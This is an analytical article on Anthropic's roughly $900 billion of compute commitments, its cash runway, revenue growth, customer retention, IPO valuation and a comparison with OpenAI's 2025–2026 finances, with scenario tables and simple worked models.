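According to the draft, about 80% of the $518 billion is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts total $413.7 billion, almost exactly that share.

The fixed share of Anthropic's computing contracts has since fallen, although the fixed amount has grown. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $671.5 billion of Anthropic contracts in mid-November, not including leases on data center buildings. It classed $441.7 billion of this, about two-thirds, as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Even under the non-cancelable contracts, Anthropic can end its agreements with all three cloud companies after a serious breach that the supplier doesn't fix, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

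### Why the total rose from $518 billion to $895 billion

The press reported five different totals within seven weeks, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the totals covered different things.

| Source of the total | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | at least $518 billion | Six partners, over roughly ten years |
| October leak | up to $750 billion | About $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation |
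| October filing | about $800 billion | Outsiders' sum of the separate contracts, because Anthropic left the total blank |
| November amendment | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases signed by early November, running through 2045 |
| Second amendment (10 November) | $900.9 billion | The same, brought up to date |

The breakdown of the October leak comes from Parekh, who took it from The Wall Street Journal. On the day of the October filing, journalists' figures for Anthropic's planned spending on compute differed widely. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn gave a figure of up to $750 billion. Two days later, Parekh and Mowshowitz both put the total at about $800 billion.

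Some of the $377 billion increase between the September draft and the November amendment was clearly new business. The SpaceX commitment grew from $84.5 billion to as much as $120.5 billion through a series of deals that ended in October. The Google cloud contract rose to $114.5 billion in the October filing and, Rijo reports, to $121.3 billion a week later. Kahn's total for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX implies that commitments to Amazon or Microsoft also grew by about $13.5 billion. Together these additions come to roughly $60 billion.

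Another $86 billion, at most, comes from deals with Nscale and Lambda, two companies that rent out Nvidia chips and were not among the six partners in September. That leaves about $230 billion. Much of it is probably rent on data centers, which Anthropic has begun to set up for itself under a program called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and power, run the buildings, and lease the capacity to Anthropic. These leases can be very long. capefearadvisors found a 20-year lease for a site in Kentucky in a July filing by the data center company TeraWulf.

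Forlini gives the rent on Anthropic Direct's five-year leases as $125.2 billion before interest. The $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases also run for five years, and the $125.2 billion could be the same leases without the interest, so adding the two figures might count them twice.

AIStockWire traced $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June. If that figure includes only the added value of the amended contracts, about two-thirds of the increase came from new commitments and the rest from a wider definition.

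These totals are payments for computing capacity, much of which doesn't exist yet, so none of them is a debt in the ordinary sense. About $451 billion of the $900.9 billion is for leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned US data center pipeline is credible. Anthropic may never have to pay part of the total, but it would then have to do without that capacity.

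### How much revenue the contracts require

The payments due this decade matter more than the total through 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of the total between October 2026 and the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year over four and a quarter years.

If Anthropic still spends 55 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, as it did in the first half, it would need revenue averaging about $190 billion a year to pay for this computing. That is 2.8 times the third quarter's annualized revenue. Revenue would reach that average if it grew about 43% a year. It grew slightly more than that in the third quarter alone, but companies rarely sustain 43% annual growth for four more years.

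The bill also rises steeply. If $69.8 billion is due in the first 12 months, the remaining $378 billion averages $116 billion a year. Anthropic's compute cost in the third quarter was about $39 billion at an annual rate.

Anthropic needs the $190 billion to keep its earlier ratio, but it could pay its bills with less. In the third quarter, it spent about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue on cash costs other than compute, which left about 73 cents for compute. At that rate, average revenue of $144 billion a year would just cover the contracts. Below that level, Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves.

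Anthropic held $131.8 billion in reserves at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale raised another $81.3 billion, which brings the total to $213 billion. The next table starts with that total. Each row assumes that 73 cents of every dollar of revenue goes toward compute, and that payments are equal each year after the first. Growth is measured from the third quarter's annualized revenue, so "10%" means revenue of $74.6 billion in the first year.

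| Revenue after September 2026 | Average yearly revenue to the end of 2030 | Cash at the end of 2030 | When cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half at once, then stays flat | $34 billion | none | August 2029 |
| Stays flat | $68 billion | none | August 2030 |
| Grows 10% a year | $88 billion | $38 billion | Not before 2031 |
| Grows 25% a year | $127 billion | $160 billion | Not before 2031 |
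| Grows 43% a year | $193 billion | $363 billion | Not before 2031 |

Growth of about 4% a year would be enough to make the cash last until the end of 2030. In the flat case, the cash would run out around June 2029 without the share sale, which adds about 14 months.

These results weaken the common comparison between Anthropic's cash and its total commitments, because the company doesn't have to pay the whole sum at once and already has substantial revenue. But in the flat case, Anthropic would spend all $213 billion on computing that its customers hadn't paid for, and its shares would lose most of their value long before the money ran out.

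The payments look lighter after 2030. About $448 billion remains for 2031 to 2045, an average of $30 billion a year, although the early years probably cost more. A lab that still wanted to compete in 2031 would spend more than this, because it would also have to replace its old chips.

### What this calculation leaves out

The table's biggest omission is the cost of future compute orders. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered so far, and the faster-growing rows assume more customers than the existing contracts could serve indefinitely. Those rows therefore overstate how much cash would be left.

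New orders could also make a slowdown much more dangerous for a lab of almost any size. Suppose Anthropic's revenue doubles to $136 billion in the first year and then stops growing. With today's contracts, it would lose about $17 billion in cash a year after that, which it could sustain for more than a decade. But if it had ordered 50% more compute for the following years during that first year, it would lose about $75 billion a year and run out of money near the end of 2030, only a few months later than if revenue had never grown.

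Other costs might not stay at 27 cents per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 they were about 35 cents, and at that level cash in the flat case would run out in May 2030 instead of August. If revenue fell by half, these costs would probably take a larger share of revenue, because salaries and rent don't fall automatically with sales. The table also leaves out taxes and equipment purchases, which would use up cash sooner. It leaves out interest on the company's reserves too, which could bring in several billion dollars a year at first.

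The amount Anthropic would raise from the share sale is uncertain by several billion dollars. Anthropic states on the cover of its third amendment that existing holders would sell 23.6 million of the shares, so about $2 billion of the proceeds would go to them. But Ingram's figures for the public and private offerings add up to $94 billion, about $13 billion more than the table assumes. The commitments added in the 10 November amendment make little difference, since they raise the amount due before 2031 by only $4.1 billion.

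Assuming even payments is also a simplification, because the bill will probably climb as new data centers open. Anthropic would then have more cash in 2028 but spend it faster afterward. No company can safely spend all its reserves, either. Suppliers and lenders would ask for better terms or more security at least a year before the money ran out, and some customers might avoid building products on a model whose maker could fail.

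### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Anthropic has to take these risks because data centers and chips take time to deliver. In April 2026, it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity that would start to arrive in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a lab that orders too little capacity loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Anthropic therefore plans around a level of growth that it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

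The newsvendor problem, a standard model in economics, shows how cautious a lab should be in reserving compute. A newspaper seller must decide each morning how many papers to buy, and loses money on unsold copies if he buys too many and on missed sales if he buys too few. Suppose Tern can reserve a unit of compute a year ahead for $1. If customers never need it, Tern loses the dollar. If they do need it and Tern hasn't reserved it, Tern can rent the unit at short notice for $1.50, which is 50 cents more than reserving it would have cost.

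Tern should reserve another unit only if customers are at least twice as likely to need it as not. At odds of two to one, the expected saving (two-thirds of 50 cents) and the expected waste (one-third of a dollar) are both 33 cents. So Tern should order for the 33rd percentile of demand, the level it expects demand to exceed two times out of three.

The answer is very different if Tern can't rent any compute at short notice. At a gross margin of 70%, a dollar of compute for serving customers brings in $3.33 of revenue, so Tern loses $2.33 of profit for each dollar of compute it is short. It should then reserve any unit with more than a 30% chance of being needed, which means ordering enough to meet the 70th percentile of demand.

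By this rule, ordering for the 10th percentile makes sense only if short-term compute costs about 11% more than long-term compute. Anthropic describes the difference as significant, so the true premium is probably higher. But the rule ignores the risk of bankruptcy. A lab that ordered only for the 10th percentile would give up some profit to reduce that risk, which may well be worthwhile because a bankrupt lab can't benefit from later growth.

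But Amodei's policy can be read as allowing larger orders. EconoTimes describes its aim as keeping Anthropic able to pay if demand is weak, and a company with $213 billion can afford some idle chips. The contracts meet that aim through 2030 unless Anthropic thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that revenue will grow by less than about 4% a year. Each large new order would make the aim harder to meet.

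So far, ordering too little computing has cost Anthropic more than ordering too much. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company scrambled for capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its tool for office work. Anthropic paid a premium on the third quarter's $5.0 billion of short-term compute, on top of any revenue it lost from customers it couldn't serve. Better forecasts might not have prevented all of this, because Anthropic had asked its big cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide, according to Parekh.

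Ordering too much could cost far more, because the contracts last much longer than the wait for delivery. Anthropic waits 12 to 18 months, then has to find a use for a TPU for five years and for a building for up to 20. A forecast that is right at delivery can still be badly wrong three years later. Customers have committed to much less, and Kahn reports only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June.

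Idle capacity under a take-or-pay contract would also push prices down. Anthropic would owe the money whether or not it used the chips, so serving another request would add almost nothing to its costs, and nearly any price would be better than leaving the chips unused. If several labs had ordered too much, each would have the same reason to cut prices, and their revenue would fall while they still had to pay for the computing. Revenue might halve this way, as in one row of the table, even if customers used more AI than before.

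### What Anthropic could do if sales fell short

Canceling the SpaceX capacity would probably save the most money. If the 90-day notice applies to the enlarged deals and the spending is spread evenly, leaving at the end of September 2027 would save up to $74 billion by the end of 2029. In the flat case, Anthropic would then finish 2030 with about $50 billion instead of running out of money in August. Anthropic can also leave a $45 billion contract with Nscale under certain conditions, according to Parekh. These exits are valuable because Anthropic can use them without anyone's agreement. If SpaceX has the same right to cancel, it could presumably take its chips back when compute is scarce.

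Slowing down training would free chips, but Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, as well as rent on its TPUs. It would save money only if it could use the freed chips in place of compute that it hadn't yet bought or could cancel. This would have worked in the third quarter. If half of Anthropic's compute went to training, stopping training entirely would have released about $4.9 billion of capacity, almost as much as the company rented at short notice. In a slump, however, Anthropic would have no customers for the freed chips, and a weaker next model could make the slump worse.

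Anthropic could also rent its spare capacity to someone else. AIStockWire notes that tenants often resell leased data center capacity as cloud computing. If Anthropic had $20 billion of idle capacity and could rent it out for 60% of what it paid, its loss would fall from $20 billion to $8 billion. The price would depend on why the capacity was idle. If customers had moved from Claude to a competitor, the competitor would need more chips and might pay well for Anthropic's. But if businesses were spending less on AI in general, every lab would have spare chips and the price would collapse.

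Some of Anthropic's capacity would also be easier to resell than the rest. Many AI developers already use Nvidia chips, but most of Anthropic's Nvidia capacity comes from SpaceX, in deals that Anthropic can largely cancel anyway. Its largest fixed leases are for TPUs, which fewer developers write software for. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also unlikely to let Anthropic freely resell cloud services in competition with their own.

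Renegotiation is more promising because the suppliers also depend on the labs. In May, The Decoder reported that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in contracts that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had signed but not yet fulfilled. A supplier, especially one that also owns Anthropic shares, might rather accept smaller payments over more years than have Anthropic stop paying.

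Contracts in this industry do change. Parekh reports that former bitcoin miners building data centers for Anthropic have renegotiated leases and pushed back delivery dates. But capacity was scarce then, the builders were late, and Anthropic wanted the space. In a slump, Anthropic would be the one asking for changes. Google or Microsoft could demand shares or better terms in return, or could enforce the contract and use the spare chips for their own models.

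Anthropic can also borrow, and in effect it already has. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's data centers and chips, much of it arranged in early 2026 before revenue jumped. According to capefearadvisors, about $35 billion of this debt belongs to a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Those lenders are relying mostly on Broadcom's ability to pay, which makes the debt a weaker test of whether investors will lend against an AI company's future growth than Epoch AI suggests.

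Forlini lists further potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If Anthropic could spend all $77 billion on its compute bills, that would cover about 14 months of losses in the flat case, though Anthropic would then also owe repayments and interest. Borrowing works best when a company is temporarily short of cash, for example because its data centers open a few months before its customers arrive, and would only delay the problem for a lab that had ordered more computing than it would ever need.

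Anthropic would also have to borrow early. An Amazon credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and capefearadvisors reports that the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's public listing. That date falls in May 2029, more than a year before cash would run out in the flat case.

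## Whether revenue will last and grow enough

Anthropic has signed compute contracts that run to 2045, but its customers have committed to little spending. According to Sacra, they had contracted for $13.8 billion of future service at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is about 11 weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It is also a fifth of what Anthropic owes for compute over the following year, so the rest of that bill has to come from customers who are mostly free to leave.

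### How much depends on a few customers

Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about $1.1 billion. Reuters did not name them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, also reports a warning in the September draft that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending.

Anthropic has become less dependent on its biggest accounts since then. The top five brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none brought in more than 10%. Sacra also reports that other customers supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue. If the same five led throughout, their share fell from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter, even though their combined spending rose from about $2.4 billion a quarter to $3.6 billion. If all five had left before the third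 quarter and costs had stayed the same, the operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $567 million.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each of which is also an investor, customer, supplier and competitor. Anthropic warned in the September draft that these roles create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The marketplace buyers are separate businesses and are unlikely to all leave at once. But Google offers Claude and its own Gemini models on the same platform, so it could steer buyers toward Gemini or demand a larger share of each Claude sale.

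Anthropic may also have to turn some revenue away. Nolan reports that the company estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Anthropic loses these customers' future spending when it cuts them off, but doing so also frees compute when it has been renting extra capacity at a premium.

### Do customers stay?

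More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Even without the top five, they averaged roughly $1.5 million each. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid around $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro. In June, Rolfes counted more than 1,000 companies paying over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier.

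Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. Net revenue retention is what a company's customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then. Rolfes had estimated 140% and gave Anthropic a high score for revenue quality partly on that basis. If the 900% covers all customers and compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, customers from the 2025 quarter supplied about three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue.

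Net retention can be this high even if many customers leave. Suppose Tern, the invented lab, has ten customers who each pay $1 million. Five leave, and the other five raise their spending to $18 million each. Revenue from the original ten rises from $10 million to $90 million, which is a net retention of 900%.

The starting date also makes the 900% look more impressive. Hobart dates the boom in Claude Code to the end of 2025, so many customers had probably only begun to experiment when the measurement started. The figure is strong evidence that businesses found new uses for Claude, but it shows little about how they would behave if a cheaper model did the same work.

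### Why growth slowed after July

Quarterly growth of 47% understates the third-quarter slowdown. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, broke the quarter into months. A run-rate of $65 billion in July means revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. If sales had stayed at that level, the quarter would have brought in $16.3 billion. Actual revenue was $17.0 billion, so growth after July added only $0.7 billion.

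Revenue therefore grew about 4% a month in August and September. From the end of 2025 to July, it grew about 33% a month, according to an estimate by the blog ZeroHedge cited by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The August and September rate depends on whether the $65 billion describes the whole of July or only its last days, but ZeroHedge's highest estimate for those months is still below 7%.

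Blodget considers whether Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers, which he calls a "high-quality problem". The $5.0 billion of short-term compute supports this, since a company with idle chips would not have paid a premium for more, although some of that capacity may have gone to training. But Anthropic also cut prices and gave discounts in the third quarter, which a company has little reason to do if it is turning customers away. Some of the discounts may have come from contracts it signed earlier. Even without any price cuts, growth would have been only about 52%.

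August is often a slow month for business software, but Blodget would have expected a recovery in September. A seasonal dip should also have affected OpenAI about as much as Anthropic.

OpenAI's figures help to separate the explanations. OpenAI was probably still growing quickly, though many investors took its September run-rate as a sign that demand for AI was weakening everywhere. Lü (2026), *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts that run-rate at about $50 billion at the end of the month, when investors had expected nearly $70 billion. Wallstreetcn gives a combined run-rate of about $100 billion for the leading labs in July. If that means Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI's share was about $35 billion, so it grew by more than 40% in two months while Anthropic grew by about 9%.

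These numbers are rough, and OpenAI records its cloud sales differently. Still, seasonal changes or a general loss of interest in AI can't easily explain such a wide gap. Mowshowitz's explanation, that Claude models were unpopular and faced a strong rival from OpenAI, fits better. A shortage of compute could also have held back Anthropic more than OpenAI.

There is also some evidence of weak demand. Wallstreetcn cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that AI use kept rising fast while spending on it was flat at best, because cheaper open models had gained share. But the data cover only Ramp's customers, and if the labs' figures are roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI together added about $20 billion of annual revenue between July and September.

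### Signs of a recovery in the fourth quarter

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in late September, too late to raise third-quarter sales much. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the little evidence available by early December supports this. The run-rate was about $71 billion in September by Blodget's method and $80 billion at the end of October by Sacra's estimate, which implies growth of about 13% in a month.

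If that outside estimate is right, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, 18% more than in the third quarter, even without further growth. Investors had hoped for a run-rate above $100 billion by the end of the year, which would take two more months of growth at about 12% a month.

### What happens to prices if competitors catch up

Dwarkesh Patel argues that a lab can charge only for its lead over the next best model. If he is right, prices could fall quickly. Suppose, for example, that a business can give a coding task to Tern's model, which succeeds 90% of the time, or to an open-weight model that costs $1 per task. Each failure costs the business $20 of an engineer's time. Tern also spends $1 per task to serve its model.

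| | Open model succeeds 80% of the time | 88% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of using the open model, with failures | $5.00 | $3.40 | $3.00 |
| Cost of failures with Tern's model | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Highest price Tern can charge | $3.00 | $1.40 | $1.00 |
| Tern's gross margin at that price | 67% | 29% | 0% |

Tern's model is just as good in the last column as in the first, but Tern no longer earns anything from it toward the cost of training. A lead of ten percentage points lets Tern charge three times the open model's price, and most of that premium disappears before the open model fully catches up.

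In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Sacra treats as a competitor in demanding reasoning and agent work as well as in cheap, simple tasks. The American company Fireworks runs it on servers in the United States and retains no customer data, which removes one reason for businesses to avoid a Chinese model. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier version of Kimi.

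Some competitors can also afford to give models away. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes points out that Nvidia could offer powerful open models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell chips. Google can build Gemini into Search and Android and run it on its own chips.

Businesses have reasons to spend less on AI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consulting firm Bain put their cost savings from AI below 10%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already cut back because of usage charges. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in the quarter after the survey, so any cuts were much smaller than the new spending.

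### Why prices might hold up

Switching costs let a lab charge more than its lead in quality would justify. If moving to the open model costs the business 50 cents per task in rewriting and testing, Tern can charge $1.50 even when the two models are equally good.

Rolfes argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. Companies have built Claude Code into the automated systems that test and release their software, and into their compliance procedures. Replacing it takes much more work than switching a chatbot to a different model.

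But many customers can switch easily. Sacra finds that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in the same market. Each product that competes with Anthropic's own customers is a new source of income, but it also gives some of them a reason to leave.

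The third quarter mildly tested whether customers would stay with Anthropic. Its revenue still rose slightly after July, despite complaints about its models. Customers may have kept their existing work on Claude but sent much of their new work elsewhere. If so, switching costs protect Anthropic's existing revenue better than its growth.

A lead in quality has also supported Anthropic's prices so far. The third-quarter price cuts lowered revenue by only 3% to 4%, far less than matching open-weight prices would have. However, Wallstreetcn reports that an index of Anthropic's token prices had reached a record low by mid-October, so lower prices may reduce revenue more in the fourth quarter.

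Anthropic also has to keep renewing its lead. In June, Rolfes cited Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic still had a weak third quarter.

Growing use may matter more than either of these protections. At the previous quarter's prices, Anthropic sold about 52% more in the third quarter, which easily outweighed the price cuts. Use can probably grow further. The accounting firm PwC, for example, used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days, and few insurers have reorganized their work to that extent. But growing use helps every other lab too.

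### The share sale and the first weeks of trading

In November, investors had to put a price on Anthropic's prospects. The company first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it settled on 980 million shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

The sale raised about $81 billion at first, but later reports give larger totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) reports a $93.5 billion IPO, which is 15% more, the usual size of the additional allotment that underwriters may buy. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) gives a total that matches the larger IPO figure plus the $26 billion private offering. If these totals are right, Anthropic has up to $38 billion more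 than the earlier cash calculation assumed, and could pay for its existing compute contracts until the end of 2030 even if revenue stayed flat.

The shares rose as much as 34% on 19 November and closed at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell as low as $85.12 the next morning. By 24 November they were trading below $83 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). On 4 December they gained 11% and closed at $91.88 (EconoTimes).

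Anthropic's costs and sales can explain little of this movement. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), the debut "failed to revive investor enthusiasm for the sector". Shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius each fell about 8% on 24 November.

### What the share price assumes

At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, or 19 times if Sacra's October estimate is right. In June, vaughncordle called a similar multiple extremely aggressive in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, because mature, high-margin software companies trade at 8 to 12 times revenue. The comparison is a little unfair, since those companies grow slowly and Anthropic's investors are paying mostly for its results in later years.

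Rolfes published a model of those years in June, based on free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, taxes and equipment. He assumes investors want a return of 12% a year and free cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. Each dollar of free cash flow in 2030 would then add about $11.40 to the company's value at the end of that year (1.03 divided by 0.09), or roughly $7.30 to its value four years earlier. To justify May's $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. Rolfes expects it to keep 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

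The next table scales his results up in proportion to the share price. This overstates the requirements by about 5%, because 2030 was closer in November than in June.

| Share price | Company value | Multiple of annualized third-quarter revenue | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $1.50 trillion | 22 | $187–210 billion | $535–700 billion |
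| $91.88 (4 December) | $1.66 trillion | 24 | $206–232 billion | $595–775 billion |
| $97 (first close) | $1.75 trillion | 26 | $218–245 billion | $625–815 billion |
| $135 (target set by the broker Canaccord) | $2.44 trillion | 36 | $303–341 billion | $870–1,140 billion |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow eight- to tenfold by 2030, or about 70% to 80% a year, to justify the offer price. Anthropic's own projections may have been lower. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the October filing, Rolfes said the $65 billion run-rate was a third of what Anthropic had projected for 2028. That implies about $195 billion in 2028, and revenue would then have to grow 66% to 89% in each of the next two years to justify the price.

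Anthropic would also need to keep far more of its revenue. Its adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, and its cash flow after buying equipment was roughly zero. If free cash flow reached only 15% of revenue, Anthropic would need more than $1.2 trillion in revenue in 2030 to justify the offer price.

These results depend heavily on what investors will pay for the company in 2030. In Rolfes's model, growth falls to 3% right after that year, which is harsh for a company that would have been growing by 70%. If investors instead paid 25 times free cash flow, Anthropic would need $94 billion in free cash flow, or revenue of $270 billion to $315 billion. Revenue would have to grow about 45% a year to get there, close to the 43% needed to keep pace with the compute contracts.

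Rolfes also set out three scenarios, with share prices here based on the number of shares implied by the November valuation.

| Scenario | Gross margin, counting all compute as a direct cost | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion | $10–16 |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion | $30–48 |
| Bull | at least 55% | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion | $64–91 |

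The offer price is in the upper half of the bull range, but the third-quarter margin was 42% by the same method, which fits the base case. Even the second quarter's 52% fell short of the bull case. Cash from the November share sale adds at most $7 a share to these values, which isn't enough to raise the base case to the offer price.

### Profitable but overpriced

Suppose Anthropic reaches $300 billion of revenue in 2030 and turns 30% of it into free cash flow. That $90 billion a year would be clear proof that an AI lab can make money. On Rolfes's assumptions, though, the company would have been worth only about $680 billion in 2026, or $38 a share. Someone who paid $83 a share would have been right that the business would be very profitable, but would still have paid more than twice what the shares were worth.

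Several investors who kept away in November had doubts of this kind. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was too high given how little anyone knew about Anthropic's protection from competitors and the size of its market. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying at the IPO, because shares in a newly listed company often fall in price later. Both objections could hold even if Anthropic is profitable.

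## Whether other labs and their suppliers make money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest competitor, is much further from making a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue on an adjusted basis, while Anthropic made 15 cents. Yet the two companies' operating results for 2025 had looked very similar.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but has not published it. In June 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported the company's 2025 accounts from audited statements, which the Financial Times also verified. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

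| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The eightfold increase in Zitron's title is in the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.1 billion to $38.5 billion. OpenAI became a for-profit company in 2025 and recorded a $41.6 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, much like the charge on Anthropic's notes. Its operating loss grew less, by a factor of 2.4.

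In 2025, OpenAI's costs rose by $2.30 for each dollar of revenue it added, and Anthropic's rose by $2.21. OpenAI's operating loss was $1.60 per dollar of revenue and Anthropic's was $1.76, so an investor with only these accounts would probably have picked OpenAI as the healthier business.

OpenAI groups its costs by purpose, so its gross margin can be calculated. The margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. But the $5.6 billion left after the cost of serving customers didn't cover the $7.3 billion that OpenAI spent on sales, marketing and administration. It would have lost about $1.7 billion even if it had done no research, so its 2025 results do not support Amodei's claim that each model pays for itself.

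### Free users, research and Microsoft

ChatGPT's free users explain only a small part of OpenAI's losses. If free use took 40% to 50% of serving costs in 2025, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, it cost OpenAI $3.0 billion to $3.8 billion, less than a fifth of the operating loss. OpenAI also spent some of its marketing budget on attracting consumers, but research cost almost as much as the whole operating loss.

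Free users have started to bring in some money. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were on course to earn $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The ads therefore earn about $1 a year per user, while serving each free user cost OpenAI three or four times that in 2025.

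OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its major shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, which was half of OpenAI's costs and more than its revenue. About $10.6 billion was for research, which Zitron believes was mostly training models, and $6.0 billion was for serving customers.

These payments are also rare evidence of how a lab divides its compute. Research accounted for 64% of the two amounts combined, whereas Amodei assumed an even split. If Anthropic divided its compute the same way in the third quarter of 2026, its gross margin was about 79%, not 71%. But OpenAI's payments may include services other than computing, and the split may have changed since 2025.

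### OpenAI in 2026

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Adjusted operating costs therefore rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, an extra $1.24 in costs for each extra dollar of revenue.

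OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that cites The Wall Street Journal. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in three months, roughly 24 times Anthropic's operating loss.

OpenAI had 41% less revenue than Anthropic but, on the adjusted measure, spent about 45% more. Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners. If cloud companies keep 20% of the Claude sales they handle, Anthropic's revenue without their share would have been about $15.3 billion, still about 50% more than OpenAI's.

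The two labs' customers are becoming more alike. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that its enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of its revenue. If that share applies to the whole quarter, enterprise customers accounted for at least three-quarters of OpenAI's growth. Dina, citing Bloomberg, attributes the recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", so some of these customers may be less profitable than earlier ones.

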